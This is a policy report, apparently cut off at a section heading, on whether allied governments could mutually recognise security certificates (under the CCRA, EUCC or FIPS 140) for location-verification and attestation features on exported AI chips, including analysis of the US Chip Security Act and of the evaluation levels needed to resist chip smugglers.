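# Mutual recognition of security certificates for location verification and attestation on AI chips

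## What would be certified, and why allies would need to trust each other's certificates

Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's security certificates for a product without repeating the technical examination behind them. Governments have relied on such arrangements since the 1990s for smart cards, firewalls, encryption hardware and similar goods. The two longest-running models are the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) and FIPS 140, neither of which was designed for AI chips. Under the CCRA, member governments recognise certain certificates that follow the Common Criteria, an international standard. FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, and the United States and Canada jointly run the programme that checks modules against it.

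The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Lawmakers and officials have therefore become interested in governance features, which are functions on or around an AI chip that let an outside party check a fact about the chip. This report covers two of them, location verification and attestation.

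Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where it should be. The check is usually for the export authority that allowed the sale, or for a vendor who has to answer to that authority. An inspector can walk through a data centre with a list of serial numbers. Ping-based location verification works from a distance. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. A good result shows that a chip licensed for Malaysia is not in Shenzhen. It does not show who is using the chip, so a chip that Chinese developers use remotely from its licensed location would still pass. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained at the same hearing of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia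 and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

An attestation is a signed statement about a chip's identity, firmware or configuration. The signing key is held in the chip's root of trust, the small protected part on which its other security functions rely. The recipient checks the signature against the vendor's record of genuine chips, then compares the reported firmware with a list of approved versions. The recipient might be a cloud customer who wants to know that a server is genuine before sending it confidential data, or a regulator who wants to know that the operator has not replaced the firmware that answers location pings. Ping-based location checks depend on the same key. A fast signed reply shows that something holding the key is near the server that sent the ping, but this establishes the chip's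 location only if nobody can extract the key from the chip.

### From a vendor's claim to a foreign government's acceptance

Suppose a vendor wants a certificate for the location function on a new accelerator (a chip built to train or run AI models). Under the Common Criteria, the vendor starts by writing a security target, a document that sets out the claims made for the product, what the laboratory is to examine, and what everyone is to assume. The claim might be that an attacker with a given level of skill, time and equipment cannot make the chip sign a location reply from a different machine. The scope might be one revision of the chip with one version of its firmware. The assumptions might include that the trusted servers are honest and are located where their operator believes they are. The laboratory does not test these assumptions, although much of the certificate's value depends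 on them.

The vendor then hires a laboratory to evaluate the product. The laboratory's staff read design documents, test the product against the written requirements and, depending on the depth of the evaluation, try to break it. They send a report to a certification body, which oversees the laboratories and in many countries is part of a government cybersecurity agency. Its officials review the laboratory's work, send back questions, and issue a certificate if they are satisfied that the evaluation was sound and the product passed. This step is called certification, or validation under FIPS 140. The last step is recognition, in which a second state treats the certificate much as if its own certification body had issued it. The second state's officials have normally not seen the chip and may not have seen the full laboratory report.

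Accreditation bodies assess laboratories, not individual chips. They examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, procedures and independence. An accredited laboratory can still miss a flaw, and a certification body can refuse a product that the laboratory has passed. A state that recognises a foreign certificate is therefore trusting the laboratory, the people who accredited it and the officials who reviewed its report.

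A certificate covers a design. If a certification body in one country certifies the location function, its finding applies to every chip of that revision running that firmware. To check whether a particular chip is in Kuala Lumpur today, somebody still has to send the pings and read the responses, and the certificate gives them a reason to believe those responses.

### One accelerator, several governments

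An AI accelerator like those Nvidia sells passes through many jurisdictions before anyone uses it. Engineers in the United States design it. TSMC fabricates the processor in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML and other equipment from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. SK Hynix or Samsung supplies the stacked memory from South Korea. A server maker builds the finished part into a rack, and an operator installs the rack in another country, say Malaysia, perhaps for a customer registered in Singapore.

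These states care about a certificate for different reasons and to different degrees. Washington wants to know that an operator cannot fake the chip's location. Taiwan matters because a chip may receive or generate its keys during manufacture and testing, so an evaluator who wants to rule out copied keys may have to examine factories outside the United States. The Dutch, Japanese and Korean contributions have little effect on whether a location reply can be trusted. Those governments have a commercial and diplomatic stake because they buy accelerators, their firms' sales depend on the rules for the finished chip, and Washington is pressing some of them to tighten their own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking equipment, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*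 (2026).

The host country is in the most delicate position, because its data centres would run a function, written by an American company to satisfy an American regulator, that reports on equipment on its soil. It will want to know that the function does what the vendor claims and nothing more, and in particular that it leaks no customer data and cannot shut the machine down. The European Union is in a similar position as a buyer. It told Washington in August 2025 that it planned to keep its security requirements for AI chips in line with American ones. In principle one evaluation could serve both the American regulator and the host country, because the laboratory that tries to forge a location reply can also look for undeclared functions.

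Mutual recognition would reduce the number of evaluations. In a hypothetical case, if five governments each insist on their own evaluation, and the vendor releases four firmware versions in a year that need one, laboratories have to do twenty evaluations. If one government certifies each version and the other four recognise its certificates, laboratories have to do only four. However, the other four governments then rely on a laboratory they did not choose and officials they cannot instruct.

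### The Chip Security Act

The most concrete proposal to make such features compulsory is the *Chip Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress that has changed a lot since Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025. The original version was short and fairly strict. It required the Secretary of Commerce, within 180 days of enactment, to mandate location verification on every covered chip before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. It required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. It also gave Commerce a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functioning of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce then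 had two more years to require whichever of these mechanisms it judged appropriate.

In July 2025, a replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025; ANS means "amendment in the nature of a substitute"), extended the 180-day deadlines to one year and listed for the first time the mechanisms that would count. Among other limits, it stated that the Act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or a location mechanism in hardware. It would also exempt firms that only fabricate chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC.

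The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, so the quotations are more reliable than the legal interpretation. The committee kept the one-year deadline but replaced the 2025 texts' requirement for location verification with one for reliable verification of whether a product "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". This test is looser because a mechanism could meet it by ruling out the forbidden destinations, without identifying the building or even the country the chip is in.

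In June 2026 Huizenga offered a further text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Under this amendment, Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms 210 days after enactment, propose regulations after 270 days, and have a final rule and a binding requirement in place after one year. The requirement would apply only as far as it matched Commerce's own recommendations. An assessment of enhanced mechanisms would follow within two years of enactment, and Commerce could take up to two years after it ended to require any of them. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026 with these deadlines intact, exporters would face a first requirement by the end of 2027 and might not face a stronger one until the end of 2030, if at all.

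The bill also softened in other ways between March and June. The committee version required the final rule to make someone tell Commerce when a mechanism failed to rule out diversion, but under the June version the rule "may" do so. Workload verification, which the May 2025 bill included as something to study, no longer appears by name. The June text is almost wholly about where chips have gone, so Congress would not be asking for proof of what a chip runs, though a regulator might still want attestation to support a ping-based check.

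Four kinds of mechanism would satisfy the June text:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce accepts that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has occurred.

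The drafters called the company statements "certifications" in July 2025 and "attestations" by June 2026. Neither word is used in its technical sense, because an employee signs the statements, with no laboratory examination or signature from the chip. Of the named options, only the ping-based check is a chip function that a laboratory could evaluate and a certification body could certify. If Commerce settled for audits and company statements, the Act would create no demand for the kind of certificate discussed here.

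Rehman regrets that Commerce may keep a register of each chip's location and user but does not have to. Rehman also objects that the "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and an operator who knows the date can rearrange the evidence. This objection is relevant to certificates too, because ping-based checks can run at any hour and without notice, which is a large part of their appeal over inspection.

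Support for the bill crosses party lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as quoted by Faisal. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives seem to have disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said they told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked for confirmation.

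Nvidia's conduct since then makes Foster's account easier to believe. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are at authorised sites, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This answers most of the "infeasible" objection, but the "untested" one is harder to dismiss, because a vendor that runs its own tool on cooperative customers learns only that it works when nobody is trying to fool it, and smugglers will try. In his *Statement of Jensen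 Huang* (2026) to the Banking Committee, Huang wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together, but he did not propose an outside test of the tool when he described it.

The bill's fate was nearly settled in early December 2026. In July lawmakers had moved to add it to the defence bill together with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, and Cooper and Burke compared the Asia provisions of the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In November the three chip measures had still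 not been included, though lawmakers thought their chances had improved after spy allegations involving Nvidia (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026).

On 3 December, Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed and, citing Bloomberg, expected the text of the defence package within days. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so inclusion would very probably mean enactment. However, both chambers still had to vote on a final text, and its wording could differ from the June amendment. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to strip an earlier chip-export measure from the same annual bill.

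### Nobody has the job of testing

The three full texts (May 2025, July 2025 and June 2026) do not specify who would test whether a given mechanism works, and neither do the passages that Rehman quotes from the March committee version. The long title of both 2025 texts refers to requiring Commerce to "issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, but no clause in either text sets a standard for testing one. None of the three texts mentions a laboratory, an accredited evaluator or a certificate for a tested product, or gives allied certification bodies a role. The June 2026 text comes closest, because Commerce would have to assess how reliable various methods are, how easily someone could tamper with them and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. An evaluator would ask the same questions, but Commerce would be assessing methods in general for a report to Congress, and no vendor's product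 would have to pass an evaluation.

The rest of the June text treats allies similarly. Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, companies, technical experts and research organisations, but the text does not require it to consult foreign governments. Commerce must also work out how the rules could apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, which implies that host states will have views on the rules.

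Still, Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and may accept "other mechanisms" it finds convincing. Nothing in the text would stop it from requiring a certificate for ping-based mechanisms in its final rule, or from accepting certificates from allied bodies. It would have about a year to decide. Building a new certification scheme in that time would be ambitious, so it would be more practical to borrow from an existing one.

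Any borrowed scheme would have to deal with three problems. The first is evaluation lag, the time between a chip or patch being ready and its certificate being issued, during which exporters must either wait or ship without a certificate. The second is lab capture, since a laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to go easy on them. The third is national-security carve-outs, the rules and habits by which a state refuses a foreign certificate, or adds its own checks, on security grounds.

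## What the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement commits its members to

If Commerce wanted to accept foreign certificates for location verification or attestation, the CCRA would give it the widest choice. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists thirty-six countries. Eighteen are "authorising" members, which issue certificates, and eighteen are "consuming" members, which only accept them. But members have agreed to accept only fairly light evaluations, designed with fairly weak attackers in mind, and no court can make a member accept even those.

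Agencies from thirteen countries signed the first version of the arrangement in May 2000. The current version dates from 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. In 2014 the members narrowed Article 2, which sets the scope, but kept the article numbers. They changed the provisions on exceptions, admission, disputes and legal effect much less, and most of the wording of those provisions comes from the CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000).

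### Who the members are

Each member is a government body, and several are intelligence agencies. The signatories in 2000 included Australia's Defence Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau and the US National Security Agency (NSA), all of which intercept foreign communications. On the current list, Spain's member is a centre inside its national intelligence service, Greece's is the National Intelligence Service, and the American scheme's address is at Fort Meade, where the NSA is headquartered. Other members are civilian, such as Turkey's standards institute. An agency whose colleagues break into foreign systems is well placed to judge whether a chip is secure, but it also has reasons to withhold some of what it knows.

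Most of the countries in the accelerator's supply chain are authorising members: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. These members recognise one another's certificates, so a Malaysian laboratory could evaluate the location function, the Malaysian certification body could certify it, and the United States would in principle accept the result, even though the function exists partly to catch chips that smugglers move through Malaysia.

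Some of the United States' closest allies could accept certificates but not issue them. The British agency stopped issuing them in 2019. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, it had concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and that few British developers wanted such evaluations. New Zealand gave up its authorising status in October 2021.

Taiwan is on neither the current list nor the BSI's list of the 2014 signatories. Its absence would not by itself prevent an evaluation, because a laboratory from a member country could still inspect TSMC's factories with the company's permission. But no Taiwanese body can issue a certificate that the members have agreed to recognise, and Taiwan has not promised to recognise theirs. Joining would be hard because Article 9 opens membership to representatives of "countries" and requires every existing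 member to consent, and most members have no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei.

### The promise and the ways out of it

The Arrangement's basic commitment is softly worded. Under Article 2, members "plan to recognise" each other's certificates, subject to their own laws, and under Article 5 each "should recognise" a certificate that meets certain conditions. The laboratory that carried out the evaluation must have used the Common Criteria and the accompanying evaluation methodology. It needs either accreditation from a recognised body and a licence from its certification body, or an equivalent legal basis in its own country. The members must have accepted the certification body, which should monitor every evaluation its laboratories carry out.

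Since 2014 the promise has covered two cases, which Common Criteria's *Certified Products* sets out:

- For any product, members recognise evaluation assurance levels (EALs) 1 and 2. An EAL is a package of evaluation work, and the scale goes up to 7.
- For a product that conforms to a collaborative protection profile, members recognise the evaluation work in that profile, which may come from any level up to EAL4. A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for one class of product. It counts as collaborative if an international technical community endorsed by the CCRA's management committee wrote it.

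In both cases a certificate can also cover flaw remediation, meaning the vendor's procedures for receiving reports of security flaws and fixing them. If a certificate is at a higher level, members need only recognize it up to the limit. For example, if a laboratory in Germany evaluates a product at EAL5 and no collaborative profile applies, the other members treat the result as EAL2.

Article 3 lets a member decline a certificate in two cases. The first is when recognising it would conflict with "applicable national, international or European Community law or regulation". The second is when the member is considering the product for a use that involves protecting classified information, and this exception applies "in respect of that application only". It would seldom apply to an export authority that wants to know whether a commercial chip is still in its data centre. The legal exception is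 much broader, because members write their own laws. A government that did not want to rely on foreign certificates for location verification could pass a regulation requiring a domestic test, then cite that regulation when refusing them.

The members are stricter about whom they admit as an issuer. A new certification body needs unanimous consent and must go through shadow certification, in which experts from existing members watch its staff do real certification work and judge whether they are competent. Poland, for example, joined as a consuming member in December 2018 and became an authorising one in February 2023. An alliance on AI chips that wanted certificates from a country with no recognised certification body today should probably expect to wait years.

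Checks are weaker once a certification body has been admitted. Under Article 6 and Annex D, experts from other members should reassess each body at intervals of no more than about five years, but they need the consent of the state they are assessing. The 2000 text includes the word "Voluntary" in the title of Article 6. A government that suspected a partner's laboratories of approving products without proper scrutiny would therefore have no right to inspect them. It might also be unable to read the evidence, because a laboratory's full report on a root of trust would contain many of the vendor's commercial secrets, and Article 8 forbids members, certification bodies and laboratories to disclose these without the vendor's written agreement.

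If the suspicion leads to a dispute, Article 11 directs the members to talk, and to take the matter to the management committee if talking fails. The committee records its findings but cannot impose a settlement. If the disagreement persists, the unhappy member may stop recognising the certificates in question and notify the committee. A member can also leave the arrangement by giving written notice under Article 16.

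Under Article 18, the arrangement has no binding effect in national, international or European law, and the members undertake not to enforce it in any court. It gives no rights to outsiders, so a vendor whose certificate a government ignored could not sue under it. A certificate is also not a warranty. If someone found a way to forge a certified chip's location replies, an export authority that had relied on the certificate would have no claim under the arrangement against the body that issued it.

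Despite these weaknesses, the CCRA has lasted for 26 years and grown from thirteen countries to thirty-six. Members mostly gain from keeping to it, since a member that refuses a certificate invites others to refuse in turn. That incentive works well for firewalls and printers, but it is much less certain to hold for a product at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China.

### What a certificate asserts

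A certificate alone does not show what a product can withstand. For that, a reader has to consult the certification report and the security target, which must accompany the certificate, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page. The CCRA's glossary defines evaluation as an assessment of whether "the claims made are justified", and the vendor writes those claims in the security target.

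The vendor therefore has considerable control over what the certificate means. For example, a security target for a location function might claim that no software on the server can read the signing key, and assume that nobody opens the chip's package. A laboratory could examine the chip carefully and find the claim fully justified under that assumption. The certificate would be accurate, but it would provide little assurance against a smuggler who can open the package and probe the chip.

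The vendor has even more freedom at EAL1, the lowest level, which requires only a limited security target that can list the security functions without deriving them from any threats. A government that receives a certificate for a governance feature would need to read the security target first. A protection profile would spare it some of this work because the vendor could no longer choose the threats.

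In 2017 the members decided that a recognised certificate would stay on the main list for five years and then move to an archive.

### Assurance levels and the attackers behind them

The seven EALs differ in how much information the laboratory sees and how thoroughly it checks it. At EAL2, according to the Common Criteria (2022), the vendor provides some design information and test results, and should not have to do much more than good commercial practice requires. At EAL4, the laboratory also examines part of the implementation, such as source code or circuit descriptions. EAL6 adds a formal mathematical model of selected security policies. A higher level means that the vendor's claims were verified more thoroughly but, as the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme points out, the product is not necessarily more secure.

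The most important component of each package for AI chips is the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), which has five grades. Each grade corresponds to an attack potential, the Common Criteria measure of the skill, time, access and equipment that an attacker is assumed to have. The grades in the table come from the 2022 edition of the standard, and the attack potentials come from the evaluation methodology, Common Criteria (2017).

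| Level | Official name | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product should resist | Recognised under the CCRA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Yes |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Yes |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Only under a collaborative profile |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Only under a collaborative profile |
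| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | As EAL2 |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High | As EAL2 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High | As EAL2 |

Vendors can also augment a level by adding a component or replacing one with a stronger version, and they mark the augmented level with a plus sign. A buyer cannot tell from the plus sign alone whether an EAL4+ certificate includes AVA_VAN.5 or some quite different addition.

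To work out the attack potential that an attack requires, evaluators score it on five factors:

- the time needed to find the weakness and exploit it, from less than a day to more than six months;
- technical expertise, from a layman to several experts in different fields;
- knowledge of the product, from public information to details that only a few individuals at the vendor have;
- the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product;
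- equipment, from ordinary tools to purpose-built machines.

The factors can partly substitute for each other, since an expert may need less time and a better tool may make up for less skill. The scores involve judgement, and according to the methodology the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Roughly, a Basic attacker is a competent person who works for days rather than months with public information and ordinary tools.

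### The smuggler is a different attacker

Members of the CCRA have agreed to recognise evaluations against attackers with Basic attack potential, or Enhanced-Basic if a collaborative profile at EAL4 exists. A smuggling network that has moved racks of accelerators into China is a stronger attacker. It owns the machines, so its engineers can work on them unobserved for as long as they like and destroy a few in the attempt. If the Chinese state helps, they may also have specialists in reverse-engineering chips, custom laboratory equipment, and perhaps a source inside the vendor. On the Common Criteria scale, such an attacker has High attack potential, or something beyond it.

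The gap is wider than it looks in the table, because a laboratory that evaluates at AVA_VAN.2 does not look for what a stronger attacker could do. According to guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency that hosts Sweden's certification body, an evaluation at that grade does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more, and the evaluator has to report only the leftover weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit. An allied government reading the results would learn nothing about how well the chip resists a well-equipped laboratory in Shenzhen, even if its resistance is poor.

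The scoring can also overstate how difficult an attack is when the attacker already owns the chips. An attack that requires a hundred samples of a product counts as difficult, which makes sense if attackers must steal the product or buy it discreetly. But someone with a diverted shipment of a thousand accelerators would need only a tenth of them. The methodology has a category for unlimited access, which would lead an evaluator to rate many physical attacks as easier, but the evaluator is likely to use it only if the security target describes an attacker who already owns the chips.

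An attack-potential score combines the effort of discovering an attack and the effort of exploiting it in one number. An export authority would want to see the two separately, because a smuggler may need to repeat the attack on many chips. The first successful attack on a product should yield a script, a step-by-step description that others can follow on another copy. For a smuggler, the cost of following the script matters more than the cost of writing it. Suppose each chip has its own signing key and extracting one takes a month of laboratory work. Even a state might find this a poor way to hide ten thousand chips. If the attack instead reveals a firmware flaw that an operator can trigger with a command, the first chip may cost millions of dollars to attack and the rest almost nothing.

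A vendor can still pay for a tougher evaluation. The methodology advises choosing a grade that matches the expected attackers, which for location verification would be AVA_VAN.5. The United States could choose to accept such a certificate from a French or Dutch body, but the CCRA would commit it to recognize only the EAL2 part of the work. Recognition of the part that deals with smugglers would need a separate agreement. The arrangement's preamble from 2000 anticipates that governments will handle some sensitive systems through other bilateral or multilateral agreements, and leaves them free to do so.

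According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is probably the highest level for which it makes economic sense to adapt an existing product line. A vendor seeking a higher level would normally plan for the evaluation while designing the chip. A vendor could still add AVA_VAN.5 to a lower package, but the laboratory would expect supporting design evidence, which the vendor may not have for an accelerator already in production.

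### Why the members cut recognition back

Under the 2000 text, members recognised certificates at EAL1 to EAL4 for any product, even without a shared protection profile. They began to abandon this at a meeting in Paris on 17 September 2012, where the management committee agreed the vision statement published as CCRA (2012). Under that statement, recognition would centre on collaborative protection profiles, which governments, vendors and laboratories would write together and several countries would use when buying products. Everyone at the meeting supported the profiles, but two nations, which the statement does not name, objected to limiting all other recognition to EAL2.

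The committee wanted the change to make evaluation results "repeatable, comparable, effective", which a general package such as EAL4 does not guarantee. Its requirements apply to a firewall and a database alike, so each laboratory has to decide what they mean for the product it is testing. The founders had conceded in 2000 that applying the criteria would often call for expert professional judgement. A deeper evaluation involves more of this judgement, and a state that recognises the certificate has to accept more of it from people it does not supervise. A shared profile reduces the problem by setting out in advance what the laboratory should test. Where no profile exists, limiting recognition to EAL2 keeps the amount of outside judgement a state has to accept small.

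Some evaluators thought this was a bad deal. In *The Price to Pay* (2012), Rasma Mozuraite Araby, a lead evaluator at the testing company atsec, described the consequences for government buyers. If no profile existed for a product, they could share the cost of an evaluation with other countries only up to EAL2, even if they needed a higher level. If a profile existed but was not demanding enough, or left out a function they cared about, any additional work would fall outside the arrangement. Vendors might then have to put the same product through several national evaluations to meet identical requirements, and governments would end up paying. Araby also thought new products would be penalized, because a product may fit no profile simply because it is new.

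Laboratories like atsec earn money from repeated evaluations, so this complaint was not obviously self-serving. But atsec also had an interest in keeping certificates valuable enough for vendors to want them.

A year later atsec (2013) renewed its criticism, noting that none of the 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website was a collaborative profile of the new kind. It also gave a different explanation for why results varied. The CCRA, it said, had never specified how technically competent its certification bodies and laboratories had to be, and had no detailed procedures for overseeing them. If this was right, lowering the recognised level only reduced the harm that unreliable work could do, without making the work more reliable.

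The members adopted the revision, with concessions. The 2012 statement had capped the profiles at EAL2 in most cases, but the 2014 text allows them to include work up to EAL4. Evaluations already under way and updates to old certificates could use the more generous rules until September 2017. Any revision required unanimous agreement, so the two dissenting nations must have been satisfied or given way.

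Each side has since turned out to be partly right. The idea was workable, as technical communities have published collaborative profiles for network devices, firewalls, drive encryption, databases, office printers and other products. But the work has been slow. The profile closest to an AI chip's root of trust covers "dedicated security components", hardware that stores and protects keys. A first document on threats and assumptions came out in December 2016, and version 1.0 followed in September 2020. Drafts of version 2.0 were still circulating in September 2024.

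AI accelerators are now in the position Araby described. None of the collaborative profiles the CCRA has announced covers location verification on an accelerator, so recognition stops at EAL2. If a new profile took as long as the one for security components, it would appear nearly three years after the deadline that the June 2026 amendment sets for Commerce's first requirement. The profile would also have to satisfy everyone from the outset, because a certificate that claims conformance to a profile cannot include extra requirements and still be recognized under the CCRA. For example, a host country that wanted the laboratory to search for undeclared functions would need to get that search into the profile.

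### How Europe went higher for smartcards

European governments recognised each other's certificates before the CCRA existed, and they did not limit recognition to EAL2. They did this through the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). Eleven countries signed the group's first agreement, which took effect in March 1998 and covered certificates under an older European standard, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. A second agreement extended recognition to Common Criteria certificates in 1999.

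The third version, SOG-IS (2010), introduced a distinction that would suit AI chips well. Participants recognised certificates for ordinary products up to EAL4, and went higher only in two designated "technical domains": smartcards and similar devices, and hardware with security boxes, such as payment terminals whose casing detects tampering. At the higher levels, they recognised certificates only from certification bodies that had shown their competence in the domain.

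Smartcards were a good place to start. Bank cards and passport chips are held by people who might want to attack them, as are diverted accelerators. A handful of European laboratories specialise in opening such chips, probing them and measuring their power consumption, and they share detailed guidance on how to rate the attacks. atsec had wanted a similar remedy for the CCRA, which was to agree on what a competent laboratory must be able to do before recognising its harder evaluations. This approach limited recognition to a narrow range of products and a small group of members.

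The European Union has since written mutual recognition into law through the EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria that builds on the SOG-IS agreement. The scheme's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), adopted on 31 January 2024. The scheme began operating on 27 February 2025. National schemes ceased to have effect that day for the products it covers, although certification bodies had another year to finish work already under way. An EUCC certificate issued in one member state is valid by law in all of them.

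The scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high", which corresponds to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. The label "high" can mislead because a product can earn it at AVA_VAN.3, where the evaluation assumes only an attacker with Enhanced-Basic attack potential, two steps below High on the Common Criteria scale. An official who wanted assurance against a state-backed smuggler would have to check the AVA_VAN grade, which the scheme's label must also show.

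A product can be evaluated at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if it belongs to a technical domain or to a category with an approved protection profile at that grade. Otherwise the national authority must approve an exception, including the evaluation method, and may do so only in exceptional cases where a domain or profile is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A complete AI accelerator fits neither domain well. Its root of trust is a better candidate because, like a smartcard chip, it is small, holds keys and needs to resist physical attack. The regulation also provides for composite products, in which a laboratory evaluates a larger product that builds on an already certified component. The laboratory that evaluated the component must share the relevant information with the one evaluating the whole product. In principle, a vendor could have the root of trust evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 and reuse the result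 for several generations of accelerator, provided the root of trust stayed the same.

The EUCC scheme is already producing certificates at levels that the CCRA does not recognise in full. In late May and early June 2026, the French body issued EUCC certificates at EAL4+ and EAL5+ for identity-document software, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of certified products. On 1 June, the same day as one of the French certifications, the American scheme certified the operating system of a Juniper network switch at EAL1. These certificates show how far French and American practice have diverged, although the EALs slightly overstate the difference in rigour. American evaluations follow protection profiles with tests written for the type of product, and the EAL does not reflect how demanding those tests are.

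European law does not bind countries outside Europe, however. While the regulation was in draft, Eurosmart (2023), which represents the smartcard industry, called international recognition a significant uncertainty and urged member states to uphold the CCRA until the EUCC had an equivalent agreement with other countries. The CCRA's members adopted a procedure for EUCC certificates in 2025, but the limits in Article 2 still apply. If a French laboratory spent months trying to extract the keys from an accelerator's root of trust and failed, Germany would have to recognise the resulting AVA_VAN.5 certificate in full, while the United States and Japan would only be committed to treating it as EAL2.

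## How FIPS 140 validation works and why it is a different kind of model

The United States and Canada issue certificates for cryptographic products jointly, so neither has to decide how much of the other's certificate to accept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) together. Each certificate carries a signature on behalf of each government.

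The two governments announced the programme on 17 July 1995 to end duplicate assessments. According to the *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (NIST and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025), each government office had previously assessed encryption products for itself, without standard requirements, and vendors had to support every assessment.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce approves the FIPS 140 standard and would also have to write the rules under the Chip Security Act, so FIPS 140 is the certification scheme Commerce could most readily use.

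### What a module is and who draws its boundary

A cryptographic module is a set of hardware, software or firmware that performs security functions, such as encrypting data or signing messages, inside an explicitly defined boundary. It can be a locked box, a software library or part of a chip. NIST (2026) publishes a list of modules under test, which on 28 November included part of a cockpit voice recorder, several Apple software libraries and a security subsystem inside a Micron controller chip.

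The vendor sets the boundary of the cryptographic module, and the laboratory tests what is inside it against fixed requirements in eleven areas, including physical security, authentication, key management and self-tests. This gives the vendor less freedom than it would have under the Common Criteria without a protection profile, where it can choose the threats and assumptions as well as the product's scope. However, the laboratory does not examine any function that the vendor leaves outside the boundary.

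The testing also differs. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, restates each requirement as an assertion that must be true of the module, then lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. This should make two laboratories more likely to agree than if each had to interpret a general requirement for each product. But the tester mostly works through a list, and FIPS 140 has no equivalent of the Common Criteria vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for attacks up to a stated strength. A module can therefore meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to an attack that the drafters did not think of. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, states that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

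### Four levels of protection

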